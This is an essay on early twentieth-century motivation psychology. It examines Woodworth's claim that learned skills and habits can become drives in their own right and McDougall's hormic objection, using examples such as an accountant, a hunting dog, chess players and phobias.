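# Can habits and learned skills become drives in their own right? Woodworth's principle and McDougall's hormic objection

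## What do "drive" and "mechanism" mean, and what was in dispute?

In the psychology of motivation, a drive is whatever moves a person or an animal to act, and a mechanism is whatever enables them to carry out the act. Hunger is a drive, and skill at bookkeeping looks like a mechanism. Suppose, though, that an accountant took her job because she needed the salary. Some years later she still needs it, but she also cares about the accounts. She will stay past six to trace forty pounds that nobody else would miss, and she is pleased when she finds it. She may still be motivated by the salary, indirectly, or by a wish to look competent, or she may be acting out of habit. It is also possible that the skill she learned for the money has become a drive in its own right.

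Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, took the last of these views, and the example of the accountant who comes to care about accounting is roughly his own. In *Dynamic Psychology*, Woodworth (1918) argued that a mechanism, once aroused, can power itself and lend power to other mechanisms. He was arguing against William McDougall (1871–1938), a British psychologist who held that all action seeks a goal and draws its force from inborn impulses. McDougall's theory is called hormic psychology, from a Greek word for impulse. In *Hormic Psychology*, Larson (2020) traces the term to McDougall's British colleague T. P. Nunn.

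The two men agreed about a good deal more than this suggests, and it is easy to put the disagreement in the wrong place.

### How the pitcher throws and why he plays

Woodworth introduced his distinction between mechanism and drive with the example of a baseball pitcher. Questions about mechanism concern how the pitcher aims, judges the distance and the amount of curve, and coordinates his movements to send the ball where he wants it. Questions about drive concern why he is playing at all, why he pitches better on some days than on others, and why he rouses himself more against some batters than others.

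Woodworth first compared drive and mechanism in simple terms to the power applied to a machine and the machine itself, which is idle without power but determines what the power accomplishes. He then thought a living creature was more like a loaded gun, because its energy is already stored and the drive only releases it. For example, a nerve impulse releases the energy stored in a muscle, and the nerve cell that sent the impulse had its own stored energy, which an earlier impulse released. Woodworth conceded that if behaviour consisted only of simple reflexes, the drive would just be the external stimulus, and distinguishing it from the mechanism would not matter much.

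Two facts of physiology persuaded Woodworth that drive can also come from inside the organism. The first is that activity in one nerve centre can add force to the action of another. Only a tap on the tendon below the kneecap will produce the knee-jerk, but clenching the fist or hearing a sudden noise just beforehand makes the kick stronger, and soft music may weaken it. The second is that a nerve centre's activity can outlast its stimulus, and during that time it can go on exciting or inhibiting other centres. An internal source of drive like this is what people ordinarily mean by a motive.

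### The dog that loses the trail

Woodworth borrowed two terms from the physiologist Charles Sherrington to connect nerve centres with recognisable motives. (Sherrington was a professor at Liverpool when he lectured on the integrative action of the nervous system at Yale in 1904 (Breathnach, 2004, *Charles Scott Sherrington’s Integrative Action*). McDougall had done some research under him.) A consummatory reaction directly benefits the animal, such as eating or escaping danger. It ends a series of acts and is followed by rest or a different activity. A preparatory reaction has value only because it leads to a consummatory one, as stalking prey leads to devouring it. Woodworth added that a preparatory reaction is felt as a state of tension, while a consummatory one brings satisfaction and a sense of finality.

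Some preparatory reactions, such as pricking up the ears, occur readily in an animal at rest. Others occur only when the mechanism for a consummatory reaction is already active. Woodworth's example is a hunting dog that loses the trail and searches until it finds the scent again. If the dog were simply passing from one reflex to the next, with each scent setting off the next few steps, it would stop when the scent gave out, or perhaps follow the trail back the way it came. No external stimulus can be producing the search, since the absence of a stimulus sets it off. Woodworth inferred that something inside the dog is driving it and is directed at catching the prey. The same inner state explains why the dog will not stop to greet another dog on the way.

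Woodworth defined a drive as "a mechanism already aroused", and therefore able to stimulate other mechanisms. On this account, a drive is a mechanism in a particular state rather than a separate kind of thing. For example, the sight or scent of prey arouses an animal's mechanism for catching and eating. The animal cannot catch the prey at once, so this mechanism stays active and stimulates the mechanisms for tracking and chasing.

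Part of Woodworth's thesis follows from his definition alone. If a drive is any aroused mechanism that stimulates another, then a learned mechanism can be a drive, in the same thin sense that a motor nerve drives a muscle. His more substantial claim, against McDougall, was open to dispute. He held that the mechanism for almost anything a person can do can keep operating without help from hunger, sex, self-assertion, curiosity or other such motives. It takes evidence, beyond the definition, to settle whether an interest in bookkeeping can do for the accountant what the pursuit of prey does for the dog.

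### McDougall's instincts and the five marks

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, first published in 1908, McDougall described a terrier that comes across a rabbit's trail and becomes blind and deaf to everything else. He thought the terrier was displaying an instinct, which he defined as an inborn disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular emotional excitement on perceiving them, and to act towards them in a particular way, or at least to feel an impulse to do so. In fear, for example, a person perceives danger, has a characteristic feeling and feels an impulse to escape. McDougall held that experience can change what a person fears and how he responds, but not the emotional core of the instinct.

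McDougall's list of these instincts, as Woodworth copied it, has twelve main entries: fear, disgust, curiosity, anger, self-assertion, submission, the parental and reproductive instincts, hunger, and the instincts to herd together, to collect and to construct. McDougall added some minor instincts and a few general tendencies, such as play and imitation. The list does not include aptitudes for music or numbers. These are capacities, abilities to think or act in a certain way that a person has even when not using them. In McDougall's scheme, capacities serve the instincts and do not motivate anyone by themselves.

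What distinguishes a real striving from a mere movement? The early book gives one test. An obstacle simply stops a mechanical process, whereas it intensifies a striving, which ends only when the creature reaches its goal, or some stronger and incompatible tendency takes over, or exhaustion sets in. In his essay "The Hormic Psychology" (1930), now a chapter of the same book, McDougall expanded this into five marks of hormic activity:

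- (a) the creature's energy flows into channels that bring it nearer to its goal;
- (b) an awareness of the present situation and of the goal, however vague, does the guiding;
- (c) the activity, once under way, tends to continue until the creature attains the goal;
- (d) it stops when the creature has attained the goal;
- (e) progress and success are pleasant, and thwarting and failure are unpleasant.

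Woodworth's dog shows (a), (c) and, as far as an observer can tell, (b). The accountant hunting for her forty pounds appears to show all five. The marks identify goal-seeking, and both men agreed that these cases involve it. They disagreed about where its force comes from, which the marks alone cannot settle. Woodworth could say that the accountant's trained grasp of the books drives the search once a discrepancy has aroused it. McDougall had to attribute the force to an inborn impulse, perhaps curiosity or self-assertion, that used the training.

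McDougall and Woodworth also disagreed about purpose, and the terms involved make this dispute easy to confuse with the one about learned skills. McDougall maintained that no mechanistic explanation can capture striving towards a goal, and by "mechanistic" he meant any explanation that leaves out the creature's foresight of results and its desire for them. Woodworth thought that questions of drive might ultimately reduce to questions of mechanism. The two disputes are separate, because someone who agrees with McDougall about foresight and desire can still think that people come to desire the exercise of a skill for itself, and someone who believes the brain is entirely a machine can still think that all its motive force comes from a dozen inherited sources.

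### Habit, skill and interest

In ordinary speech, the accountant might be in the habit of checking the books, good at it, and interested in it. The debate often shifts between these three descriptions, although any one can easily be true without the others.

A skill is an ability. Woodworth drew on studies of people learning to type, who begin by finding single letters and, after much practice, write whole words and even familiar phrases as single acts. He called these larger acts "higher units" and thought that skill consisted very largely in using them. Being able to type well doesn't imply any wish to type, and a first-rate typist may hate typing and never do it again after she retires.

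A habit is a learned response that a cue sets off. In the stricter sense that later became usual in the laboratory, the response also does not depend on the current value of its result. Someone who reaches for a light switch during a power cut has a habit of this kind, but not a strong desire to use light switches.

For Woodworth, an interest feels something like an emotion, and in behaviour it is a drive to use the capacity to which it belongs. He thought people find an activity interesting when they are good enough to succeed at it but still meet some difficulty. Once practice has removed all the difficulty, the activity becomes automatic and the interest goes. So past a certain point, repetition should strengthen a habit but weaken an interest. This matters for the accountant because Woodworth expected McDougall to explain her behaviour by habit. McDougall had allowed in 1908 that habits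 gain motive power through repetition, although he insisted that they derive from instincts and form only in their service. If the two accounts differ in substance, they should lead to different predictions about her twentieth year of identical ledgers.

### Four things that "becomes a drive" can mean

Even when habit, skill and interest are kept apart, the claim that a learned activity has become a drive can mean at least four things. The classification below helps avoid confusing different kinds of evidence. It is not Woodworth's or McDougall's, and it is not standard in psychology.

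The weakest meaning is *persistence*, in which an act continues after its original motive or reward has gone. A man starts driving home by a longer route to avoid roadworks, and still goes that way a year after they have finished. This does not show that he has a drive to take the long route. The traffic lights may have become a cue to turn, whether or not he wants anything along the road. He may not know that the works are over. Or he may have come to like the bakery he passes, in which case he has a new motive and the detour is still only a means. McDougall's test of the obstacle also suggests that he has no drive to take this route. If the council closed it, he would presumably take another road home and forget about it, unlike the dog when it loses the scent.

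*Self-maintenance* means that an act, once begun, continues on that occasion without help from an outside motive. Suppose a woman picks up a crossword to fill ten minutes on a train, and when the train reaches her stop she stands on the platform to finish it. Her wish to kill time explains why she started the puzzle, but not why she stayed to finish it. This is the first half of Woodworth's principle, that an aroused mechanism can furnish its own drive. But the drive need not outlast the occasion. She may never have bought a crossword, and tomorrow, with no newspaper on the seat, she may be content to look out of the window.

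In *seeking*, the agent spends effort or money to get the chance to perform the act. For example, an amateur pianist who is away from home for a fortnight finds a practice room across the city and hires it by the hour. Her hotel has no piano to act as a cue, so she doesn't seem to be merely responding to what is in front of her. Like the dog's search, hers starts because something is absent. It also passes McDougall's test, since an obstacle makes her try harder.

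In *recruitment*, the second half of Woodworth's principle, the wish to perform the act also motivates other acts or new learning. The pianist takes on extra shifts to buy an instrument, then teaches herself to tune it. Tuning is tedious and makes no music, and she would not have learned it if she had not wanted to play. Playing now motivates tuning as the capture of prey motivates tracking. This is very nearly Woodworth's own definition of a drive as a mechanism that sets other mechanisms to work.

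Seeking and recruitment, unlike persistence, therefore come close to what both men meant by a motive force. They are good evidence against the idea that the pianist plays from habit alone. They are weaker evidence against McDougall, who could accept every detail of her story and ask what she gets out of playing. If it is applause, her motive for practising may be self-assertion, and the skill only a means to that applause. Answering him would require showing that she seeks out the piano when no such outside motive is at work, or that her seeking rises and falls with the state of the skill itself.

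## Why did Woodworth think a learned mechanism could supply its own drive?

Woodworth argued mostly from examples readers could check against their own experience, such as how children take to music, along with one laboratory study of people learning to type. He ran no experiment to test whether people seek a skill for its own sake. Yet he applied his principle to every mechanism except perhaps some of the simplest reflexes. Georgene and John Seward's encyclopedia article *Woodworth, Robert S.* traces the idea to his student days, when he was already dissatisfied with how vaguely psychologists wrote about motives.

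### What the physiology allows

Woodworth held that a drive is only a mechanism that stays active and excites other mechanisms. On this view, nothing in the nervous system limits drives to inherited mechanisms, so a learned one can also be a drive. "Any mechanism might be a drive," he wrote, although he thought some were likelier candidates than others. A mechanism that can do its work at once soon becomes inactive, but one that depends on other mechanisms stays active and excites them, as the hunting dog's mechanism for catching prey does.

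Nobody can balance a set of books at once either, so the accountant's training seems to qualify. But the dog's drive only has to last as long as the hunt, while the accountant goes home, sleeps and comes back still interested. Lingering nervous activity might sustain a search for an afternoon, but hardly an interest for a career, so the ledgers have to arouse her interest again each morning. Woodworth didn't think this was a great obstacle, because he believed capacities need little stimulus to start and tend to stay active once started.

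McDougall had written that an organism without its instincts would lie motionless, like clockwork without a mainspring. Woodworth thought this made living things far too inert, and called it "rather grotesque when applied to children". A well-fed, well-rested baby kicks, coos, looks around and attends to every sound, and it is hard to say what powerful impulse drives all this. Woodworth also asked why only the instincts on McDougall's list should have motive force. Curiosity adapts people to surroundings that keep changing, and the capacity for number adapts them to one feature of those surroundings. He saw no obvious reason why curiosity should be a drive and the capacity for number only a passive tool.

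This is a fair challenge to McDougall, but it only shifts the burden of proof. McDougall's list could be arbitrary even if arithmetic has never motivated anyone. The baby's kicking is unlearned, so it is no evidence that training can create a new motive.

### One child takes to music, another to numbers

Woodworth accepted that general motives often get people started. A teacher can persuade a boy to try singing by having him compete with another child, or by suggesting that he isn't man enough to do it. A musical boy soon becomes interested in the music itself and no longer needs prodding, but an unmusical one drops out and makes fun of singing and of the children who are good at it. Curiosity likewise gets almost any child started on plants or numbers because they are new, but one child then goes a long way unaided while another needs constant pushing. The second child may later do a great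 deal on his own initiative in some other subject.

Woodworth admitted that a child who is good at one thing tends to be fairly good at others, which general ambition or curiosity might explain. But he thought these motives could not explain why almost every child has a particular forte. He also stated the obvious reply, that general motives might supply all the drive, and a child simply achieves most where that drive has a good mechanism to work with. On this view, children have much the same motives but different gifts, and a girl with a good ear practises the violin because she wants success and succeeds at it.

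The differences between children do not refute this reply, and Woodworth did not claim that they did. He also regarded musical and mathematical gifts as inborn, so winning this argument would have shown only that McDougall's list of inborn motives was too short, not that a learned skill can supply its own drive.

### Absorption in a task

Woodworth argued that the reply leaves out absorption. When people force themselves to attend to something for the sake of an outside motive, their attention keeps wandering and they have to bring it back. He thought little reading or study gets done in this state. In his view, an outside motive can get someone to start reading, but to make any progress they have to become interested in the subject itself, and then no outside motive seems to be sustaining the activity.

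Woodworth went further and claimed that outside motives get in the way. Someone who has prepared thoroughly for a public performance may break down because he cannot stop wanting to do well in front of the audience. He may have agreed to perform because he wanted to distinguish himself, but that wish will spoil the performance if it stays on his mind. Woodworth's extreme case was the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was said to become so absorbed in his work that even serious personal news did not distract him. Woodworth did not vouch for the story, but he thought such absorption typical of highly original work and could not believe that hunger, rivalry or sex was driving Gauss at such times.

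The trouble with this argument is that a person need not be attending to their motive for an activity. A man running from a bull is absorbed in reaching the gate. He isn't thinking about his fear, and he would probably climb the gate less well if he were. But he is running because he is afraid, and would stop if he noticed the bull was tethered.

Woodworth gave an example with the same difficulty. He sets out for a train in plenty of time, and on the way habit, or interest in the walk and what he sees, carries him forward from moment to moment. His wish to catch the train becomes partly dormant, but it stays active enough to keep him on course and revives fully if something blocks his way. This description is believable, but it means that an outside motive can keep steering an activity that appears to be running by itself. To find out whether the walk had become its own drive, one would have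 to cancel the train and see whether he kept walking.

Absorption therefore gives some support to self-maintenance, although the crossword solver on the platform is better evidence than Gauss, because her original reason for doing the puzzle has clearly gone. Absorption is not evidence of seeking, since people can become absorbed in whatever film happens to be on without looking for it. It is not evidence of recruitment either, since someone can be absorbed in playing the piano for an hour and still be unwilling to work extra shifts to buy one.

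### Learning to type

Woodworth argued that habit might keep the accountant working in a trade she already knew, but that it could not explain how she learned it. His evidence came from W. F. Book's *The Psychology of Skill* (1908), a study of people learning to type.

As Woodworth reports the study, a learner who can strike any letter as soon as he thinks of it may suppose he has learned to type and only needs to speed up. If he keeps trying to go faster, he eventually finds himself typing familiar words as single acts. This change comes without planning, when he feels fresh, is in good physical condition, and is doing his utmost to improve and is hopeful that he will. Woodworth concluded that progress beyond a fairly low level requires the learner to become completely absorbed in typing, and does not come automatically or from great effort of will alone.

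This is a reasonable answer to the appeal to habit. Repetition might make the old letter-by-letter movements quicker, but the learner has acquired a new method. The example is also closer to recruitment than anything in the argument from absorption. If an interest in typing leads someone to learn new and larger movements, one learned mechanism has helped to motivate the learning of another.

It is not clear, though, that the interest in typing was responsible. Book's learner was trying to type faster, and Woodworth wrote elsewhere in the book that people are driven to combine small movements into larger ones by "the struggle for speed, efficiency, economy", or in a word, for success. McDougall could call this self-assertion. Absorption may be necessary only because distracted people learn less, whatever made them want to learn. Progress may also cause the absorption, since typing whole words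 is presumably less tedious than typing single letters. Woodworth gave no figures that would distinguish between these possibilities. A study of people practising also cannot show whether any of them would have sought out a typewriter afterwards.

### When the means becomes an end

The idea that people can come to want a means for its own sake predates 1918. John Stuart Mill used it in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) to explain the love of virtue and the love of money. He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Because people associate it with the things it buys, they come to desire it for itself, sometimes very intensely. He thought virtue can likewise begin as a means to happiness and become a part of it.

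This was awkward for Mill, who also held that people desire only pleasure. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore thought that Mill had plainly contradicted himself by granting that people often desire money "in and for itself". McDougall was in a similar position. He held that the original impulse supplies the motive power for everything a person does as a means to its end, but he also remarked that nothing is more common than for earning money, at first purely a means, to become an end in itself.

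Woodworth quoted this remark against McDougall. If earning can become an end, he argued, it is truer still that an accountant becomes interested in accounting and a designer in designing, without constantly thinking about pay. On McDougall's principle, anyone who knew that a man had taken up teaching for a living would know the motive for everything he did as a teacher, and the man's apparent interest in his pupils would be an illusion. Woodworth thought the principle would also mislead employers, who would conclude that there was no point in trying to interest their staff in the work. He added that life would be unbearably dull if most of what people did all day had no attraction of its own, though even if that is true, it is not evidence that the work is attractive in itself.

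Money was not the best example for Woodworth's purpose. McDougall's list of instincts includes one to collect, so McDougall could say that this instinct had simply become attached to coins. And on Mill's account, a miser may love money because of what it once stood for, without being skilled at anything.

Woodworth himself explained how means become ends by pointing to the activity itself. Somebody may start moving a heavy stone for a practical reason, but once he has started, the job becomes a contest with the stone. He enjoys the struggle and the success without thinking about what the stone is for. In support, Woodworth cited the economist Thorstein Veblen, who held in *The Instinct of Workmanship* that people aim to make good use of the available means, and enjoy doing so, for its own sake.

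These explanations predict different things about the accountant. If her interest spread from the salary by association, she might become attached to any part of the job that goes with being paid, however easy. If Woodworth was right, she should care most about the parts that test her. She might, for example, enjoy tracing the missing forty pounds but be bored by stamping dates on invoices.

### Chess, golf and the point where interest fades

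Woodworth's clearest examples of learned drives were chess and golf. He thought players are driven by an interest in the particular game, which they acquire in learning it. He found it quite inadequate to say that chess players play out of curiosity and golfers out of a general tendency to manipulate things. Curiosity, he argued, is a collective name for many impulses rather than a single force that can drive any activity. Each impulse depends on some ability to perceive or understand a particular thing, so someone who couldn't follow a game of chess could not be curious about the position on the board. A baby is first curious about bright lights and sharp contrasts, then about people and objects as it learns to tell them apart, and only later about how they are related.

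Woodworth continued to think along these lines. In a 1947 paper that the Sewards quote, he described perception as having its own motive, which he called "the will to perceive".

The games are also the closest Woodworth came to evidence that people seek out an activity for its own sake. He pointed out that people sail boats, drive horses and chop down trees for amusement, with nothing to gain by it. Someone who takes an axe to the woods on a Saturday is seeking out the activity, not just finishing something he had already started. But Woodworth did not rule out other motives. Such a person might want exercise or company, and a chess player may want to win.

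Woodworth thought these interests arise when people meet a difficulty they can overcome without their utmost effort. Obstacles that are too great are merely annoying. He also set a limit at the easy end of the scale, writing that a mechanism is a drive when it has "reached a degree of effectiveness without having yet become entirely automatic".

Woodworth expected the drive to grow as a person becomes competent and to fade as the skill approaches perfection. For example, a six-year-old who has just grasped noughts and crosses may want to play all afternoon, while an adult who knows how to force a draw does not want to play at all. Chess is different because a player who improves always finds better opponents, so some difficulty remains. Woodworth thought that a man who goes into business for the money will likewise become interested in its problems, provided the job does not become mere routine.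 He believed that the division of labour had already made some factory work so routine that workers could scarcely take an interest in it.

The limit distinguishes Woodworth's theory from explanations that appeal to general motives or to habit. If general curiosity or ambition supplied all the force, we would still need to explain why the desire to play rises and then falls as the player gains mastery.

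However, Woodworth stated as a general principle that people are interested in overcoming difficulties, and he wrote of an impulse to do so. This is a serious problem for his account, because such an impulse looks very much like the kind of general motive he was trying to do without. McDougall could have added it to his list and treated chess as one of many ways of satisfying it. Woodworth could reply that difficulty does not exist in the abstract, and that a chess problem is difficult in an interesting way only to someone who has learned the game. But hunger can also be satisfied only by particular foods, and nobody concludes that there is a separate drive for each food.

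One could test this by taking chess away from the player and teaching her bridge until she plays it equally well. If she only wants the right level of difficulty, a good game of bridge should satisfy her. If she still wants chess, the drive is more specific. Woodworth described no such comparison, though later psychologists did study challenge and interest in the laboratory.

### What does "drive" mean here?

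Another passage in *Dynamic Psychology* is hard to reconcile with the limit. Woodworth describes a person who computes for a living and sees the numbers eight and five. Thirteen and forty are both familiar answers, and which one comes to mind depends on whether the person intends to add or multiply. He calls this intention a "mental set", and also a drive, because it strengthens one group of associations and holds back the other. He says that with enough training the set becomes almost automatic and hardly enters consciousness, but remains just as effective. So practice apparently leaves this drive intact, although it is supposed to remove the drive from chess or bookkeeping. The difference between "almost" and "entirely" automatic only slightly reduces the conflict.

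The most likely explanation is that Woodworth was using "drive" in two senses. A mental set is a drive only in the weak sense that it steers other mechanisms. It does not make anyone want to do sums. The chess player's interest is supposed to make him want to play, and only this wanting should fade when a skill becomes automatic. Steering can continue indefinitely, as when an experienced typist's fingers produce a whole word while she thinks about something else.

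A reviewer signing as A. T. (1918) quoted the book's definition of a drive as an aroused mechanism and complained that "lucidity fails to appear". A. T. disliked most of the book, partly because it ignored clinical psychology, and offered no argument on this point beyond the quotation. But the complaint is fair. If any mechanism can be a drive, calling skill at chess a drive does not tell us whether it only guides a player's moves once he has sat down or also motivates him to go out and find a game.

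## What did McDougall object, and does his objection hold?

McDougall thought that only an inborn impulse could make a chess player look for a game. He criticised Woodworth at length in *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion* (1920), an article in the journal *Mind*. Ten years later he made the case again, more briefly, in an essay for Carl Murchison's *Psychologies of 1930*, to which Woodworth also contributed. In that essay he considered four proposed additions to the hormic theory, including Woodworth's, and rejected them all.

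In *The Hormic Psychology*, McDougall took Woodworth to mean that every capacity is also an impulse to use it. On this reading, learning to recite the alphabet or solve quadratic equations also gives a person a tendency to do so. McDougall thought this was a modern form of the old doctrine that ideas are forces.

Woodworth wrote that a mechanism can furnish its own drive "once it is aroused". McDougall's arguments often depend on ignoring this condition and treating the principle as a claim that everything a person has learned presses for exercise all the time. That claim sounds absurd, since few adults feel any pull towards the alphabet.

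### Why so few skills are in use at once

McDougall asked what determines which few of an adult's thousands of capacities are in use at any moment, if every capacity tends to exercise itself. An older school of psychologists had answered that one idea calls up the next by association, but he considered that view long discredited. He held that capacities are "latent machinery" and that an impulse activates whichever ones will serve its goal, largely through the links between them. For example, hunger leads a man to remember where the bakery is and how to count out his change, but not to solve equations.

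Woodworth compared a person to a big factory in which most of the equipment is idle until something starts it, and he devoted a chapter to how a person comes to do one thing rather than another. McDougall's objection would be a serious one against the view that all of a person's skills act as drives all the time.

His explanation was mainly that nature or training links each action to certain stimuli. An animal that is able to flee will not do so until it meets something it fears. When several stimuli compete, an intense, sudden or moving one has the advantage, and so does a response that practice and past success have strengthened. Two aroused mechanisms can also block each other. Woodworth described experiments on dogs in which a cut across the spinal cord had disconnected the hind legs from the brain. Pinching one hind paw makes the dog draw up that leg and straighten the other. Pinching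 both paws at once still makes it draw up one leg and straighten the other, rather than half-raise both.

McDougall also had to explain why instincts are not always active. He credited people with a dozen instincts, but people do not eat, flee and court all at the same time. If he could say that an instinct stays inactive until the right object arouses it, Woodworth could say the same of a skill.

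If a skill has to be aroused before it can drive behaviour, Woodworth may be able to explain why a chess player at the board goes on playing. It is less clear how he can explain why the pianist hired a practice room, since her hotel had no piano to arouse the skill. He could answer that a thought is enough, because he held that ideas can act as stimuli. A tune in her head might arouse the mechanism for playing, which cannot complete its action without a piano and so drives her to look for one, as the sight of prey drives the dog to hunt. This is consistent with the rest of his theory, but he offered no evidence that it happens.

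McDougall could also have found some support in Woodworth's account of selection. In one of Woodworth's main examples, a cat in a cage with food outside attacks one part of the cage after another and ignores a spot where it could lie down comfortably. Woodworth explained this by a drive to get out and eat, which strengthens some responses and suppresses others. McDougall thought instincts use capacities in just this way. Woodworth thought a learned interest can do the same. For example, a beginner in botany who has a question in mind will notice parts of plants that have been in front of him all his life. McDougall would have attributed this to curiosity, and we can't tell whether McDougall was right from how the question directs the botanist's attention.

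### Nursery rhymes and school French

McDougall next argued from skills that people keep for years without using. A man learns nursery rhymes and fairy stories as a child, forgets about them for decades, and recites them again when he has children of his own. McDougall thought the man recites them again because the interest for which he learned them has revived. If the ability to recite them had any force of its own, one would expect some sign of it during those decades.

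The example does not quite fit the explanation. A child presumably learns "Humpty Dumpty" because he likes the sound of it, or because it pleases his mother. Thirty years later he wants to quieten a baby, so it would be more accurate to say that he is using the old rhymes to serve a new interest. If anything, this suits McDougall better, because it suggests that the ability can serve any motive. He made a similar point in a footnote to the essay, where he noted that a running dog uses many of the same movements whether it is chasing prey, escaping from a larger animal or hurrying to join a crowd of other dogs.

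But an ability that serves several motives may also be attractive in itself. Someone who uses a bicycle to get to work, go shopping and escape barking dogs may also enjoy cycling itself.

Woodworth could easily accept the nursery rhymes. In his factory analogy, unused equipment is not thrown out. It grows stiff and rusty, but if demand returns it works as well as it can, perhaps after some limbering up or rebuilding. He also thought that an act loses its interest once it is entirely automatic, as reciting "Humpty Dumpty" must be.

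A skill that is still difficult would have been a better example for McDougall. Many people leave school able to hold a conversation in French with some effort, which is about the stage at which Woodworth said that every mechanism is a drive. Yet many of them never want to speak French again. Woodworth could reply that nothing at home arouses the skill, but then they should become keen to use it when they visit France. Some do, but others speak English there. So McDougall was right that being fairly good at something is not enough to make a person want to do it. His examples don't count against the weaker claim that a skill sometimes has this effect.

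### A fear of running water

McDougall then considered the language of psychoanalysis, which seems to favour Woodworth. Freud and other psychoanalysts wrote of ideas charged with emotional energy, as if an idea could have a force of its own. McDougall thought this was misleading because even in Freud's theory the energy comes from an instinct, usually sex, and the idea has only become connected to it.

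McDougall gave the example of a person with a phobia of running water, who may panic at the sight of it, at long intervals, for many years. He asked whether the phobia could contain a complete fear system in addition to the original one. Someone afraid of streams, spiders and lifts would then have four such systems. He thought it far more likely that the person had only one and had acquired a new way of setting it off. He wrote that recognising running water depends mainly on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and he placed the fear response mainly in the thalamus, deeper down. On this account, the person only has to acquire a connection between the two.

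This is a good, simple explanation of phobias. It shows why someone who panics at a stream wants to get away from it, as people do from anything else that frightens them. Experimenters later studied what this kind of learned fear can motivate an animal to do.

Woodworth had already said nearly the same thing, however. He pointed out that people come to laugh at things that did not originally amuse them, and that every instinctive tendency can become attached to new stimuli in this way. He also accepted that several tendencies can combine around one object, as protectiveness, amusement and pride do in a parent's feeling for a child. The phobia McDougall describes is, like the laughter, an old motive with a new stimulus. But Woodworth treated the interest in chess and golf separately, as a new motive.

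To extend his argument from the phobia of streams to chess, McDougall would have to show that the game has become a new trigger for some older system. Nobody doubts that the system behind the phobia is fear, but the one behind chess might be curiosity, self-assertion or the instinct to fight, and it might differ from player to player.

The worry about duplication also depends on what one thinks a drive is. McDougall saw fear as an elaborate apparatus, and it would be odd for a person to develop another one for every phobia. Woodworth's drives need no such apparatus. A woman who has spent ten years learning chess already has the mechanism, and it only has to stay active. But Woodworth lacked a good reason to think that this lingering activity amounts to wanting to play.

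Hearing that she plays because she enjoys it would not have changed McDougall's mind, because he argued that pleasure always depends on an impulse the person already has. A man enjoys his dinner only because he has an appetite for food. The same may be true of the accountant, who would hardly be pleased to find her forty pounds if she had not wanted to find them. But it follows only that some impulse comes before the pleasure, not that she was born with that impulse.

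### How McDougall changed his mind

McDougall had earlier given learned behaviour a larger role. In the passage of his *Social Psychology* that Woodworth quoted, he counted habits among the motive powers of the mind, although he thought few became as powerful as the principal instincts. By 1930 he allowed at most "the very smallest modicum" of truth in Woodworth's doctrine. He also wrote that the earlier book had made inborn impulses the only sources of motive power. He could defend this description by saying that habits originally derive their force from instincts, but it makes his theory simpler than it was in the passage Woodworth quoted.

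In between, McDougall had quarrelled with the philosopher John Dewey. Dewey welcomed McDougall's work on instincts in 1917, but in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he argued that habit was the key to social psychology. He called habits "demands for certain kinds of activity" and held that they make up the self and form people's desires. He thought that a habit stays active when a person is prevented from acting on it, and comes out in wishful thinking. For example, someone who runs every morning and then sprains an ankle may spend the week watching joggers and wishing to join them.

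McDougall's *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* replied in 1924 that Dewey used the word "habit" for nearly everything a person learns, from a way of standing to independence of judgment, and so failed to distinguish very different things. McDougall maintained that motor habits are "mere inert machinery" and need an impulse from an instinct to set them going. He suspected that Dewey half knew this, because after introducing impulses in his book, Dewey almost always wrote of "impulses and habits" together. Dewey had also claimed that all of a person's habits are in continued operation, so McDougall's later question about why so few capacities are active at any moment would have suited Dewey better than Woodworth.

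McDougall's earlier theory allowed that twenty years of repetition could make the accountant's bookkeeping a motive of some strength, even if it first served another purpose. On his later theory, repetition has given her only a skill, so if she still stays late to use it, some instinct must be motivating her now. The later claim is bolder but also easier to test, provided one can say which instinct.

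McDougall made an exception for sentiments. A sentiment, such as love of a child or of one's country, is a lasting organisation of several instincts around an object. He agreed that sentiments have force of their own, because they have instincts built into them. In the 1930 essay he wrote that the instincts lose their individuality when they combine, and that "true novelties of desire" emerge.

Presumably, a person can have a sentiment for a skill. A violinist may love playing much as a patriot loves France. McDougall could then agree with Woodworth that her desire to play is not innate and that no single instinct explains it. He would still insist that its force originally came from instincts. But if those instincts have lost their individuality, nobody could identify them by examining her desire as it is now, so the two men would disagree mainly about the desire's history.

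### Who has to prove what

McDougall said he could find no clear case of a capacity with driving power, but many capacities that lacked it. He admitted that he could not conclusively prove that no capacity has driving power, but he thought the burden of proof lay on his opponents.

It seems reasonable to ask McDougall's opponents for an example, since one clear case of a skill that motivates somebody would refute him, while no number of skills that don't could prove him right. However, the capacities he discussed in the essay were reciting the alphabet, solving quadratic equations and remembering things from the nursery. He left out chess and golf, which were Woodworth's best examples and much harder to dismiss.

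McDougall doubted that an interest in chess drives the chess player, but his own claim that an inherited impulse does so also needs evidence. A man's playing chess every evening is no better evidence of curiosity than of an interest in chess. McDougall thought the hormic theory had the advantage of being complete without Woodworth's addition, and a theory with fewer kinds of motive is preferable if it explains the facts equally well. But the hormic theory may look complete only because he could stretch the instincts to cover anything people turn out to want.

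### Could anything count against the hormic theory?

McDougall would say that a person or an animal seeks a particular goal because it is their nature to do so. He thought this simple answer had deep significance, but it could be given for any goal.

McDougall could always find an instinct to explain chess, because he could freely add new ones to his list, as his treatment of pain shows. He believed that bodily pain spurs people to act by frightening them. But he wrote that if pain sometimes did this without fear, psychologists would have to assume a separate instinct of withdrawal, much like the instinct to scratch an itch.

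Woodworth wrote that he would have to agree entirely with McDougall if McDougall meant by "instinct" any inborn tendency to react, because a creature without any such tendency would never do anything and so would never learn anything. In that sense all motives do rest on instinct, but that doesn't settle whether the accountant has come to care about accounting. The psychologist Knight Dunlap, whose 1919 paper had set off a long controversy over instincts, made a related complaint in *Instinct and Desire*. He dismissed the old conception of instincts as "mere teleological classifications of behavior", meaning that psychologists were sorting actions by the ends they serve and then crediting each group to an inherited mechanism about which they could say very little.

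Jusmani (1969), in *McDougall's hormic theory and its influence on subsequent psychological thought*, quotes a more favourable judgement from Smith. Although Smith was a critic of McDougall, he granted that McDougall's system suggested a large number of hypotheses, many of which had proved testable.

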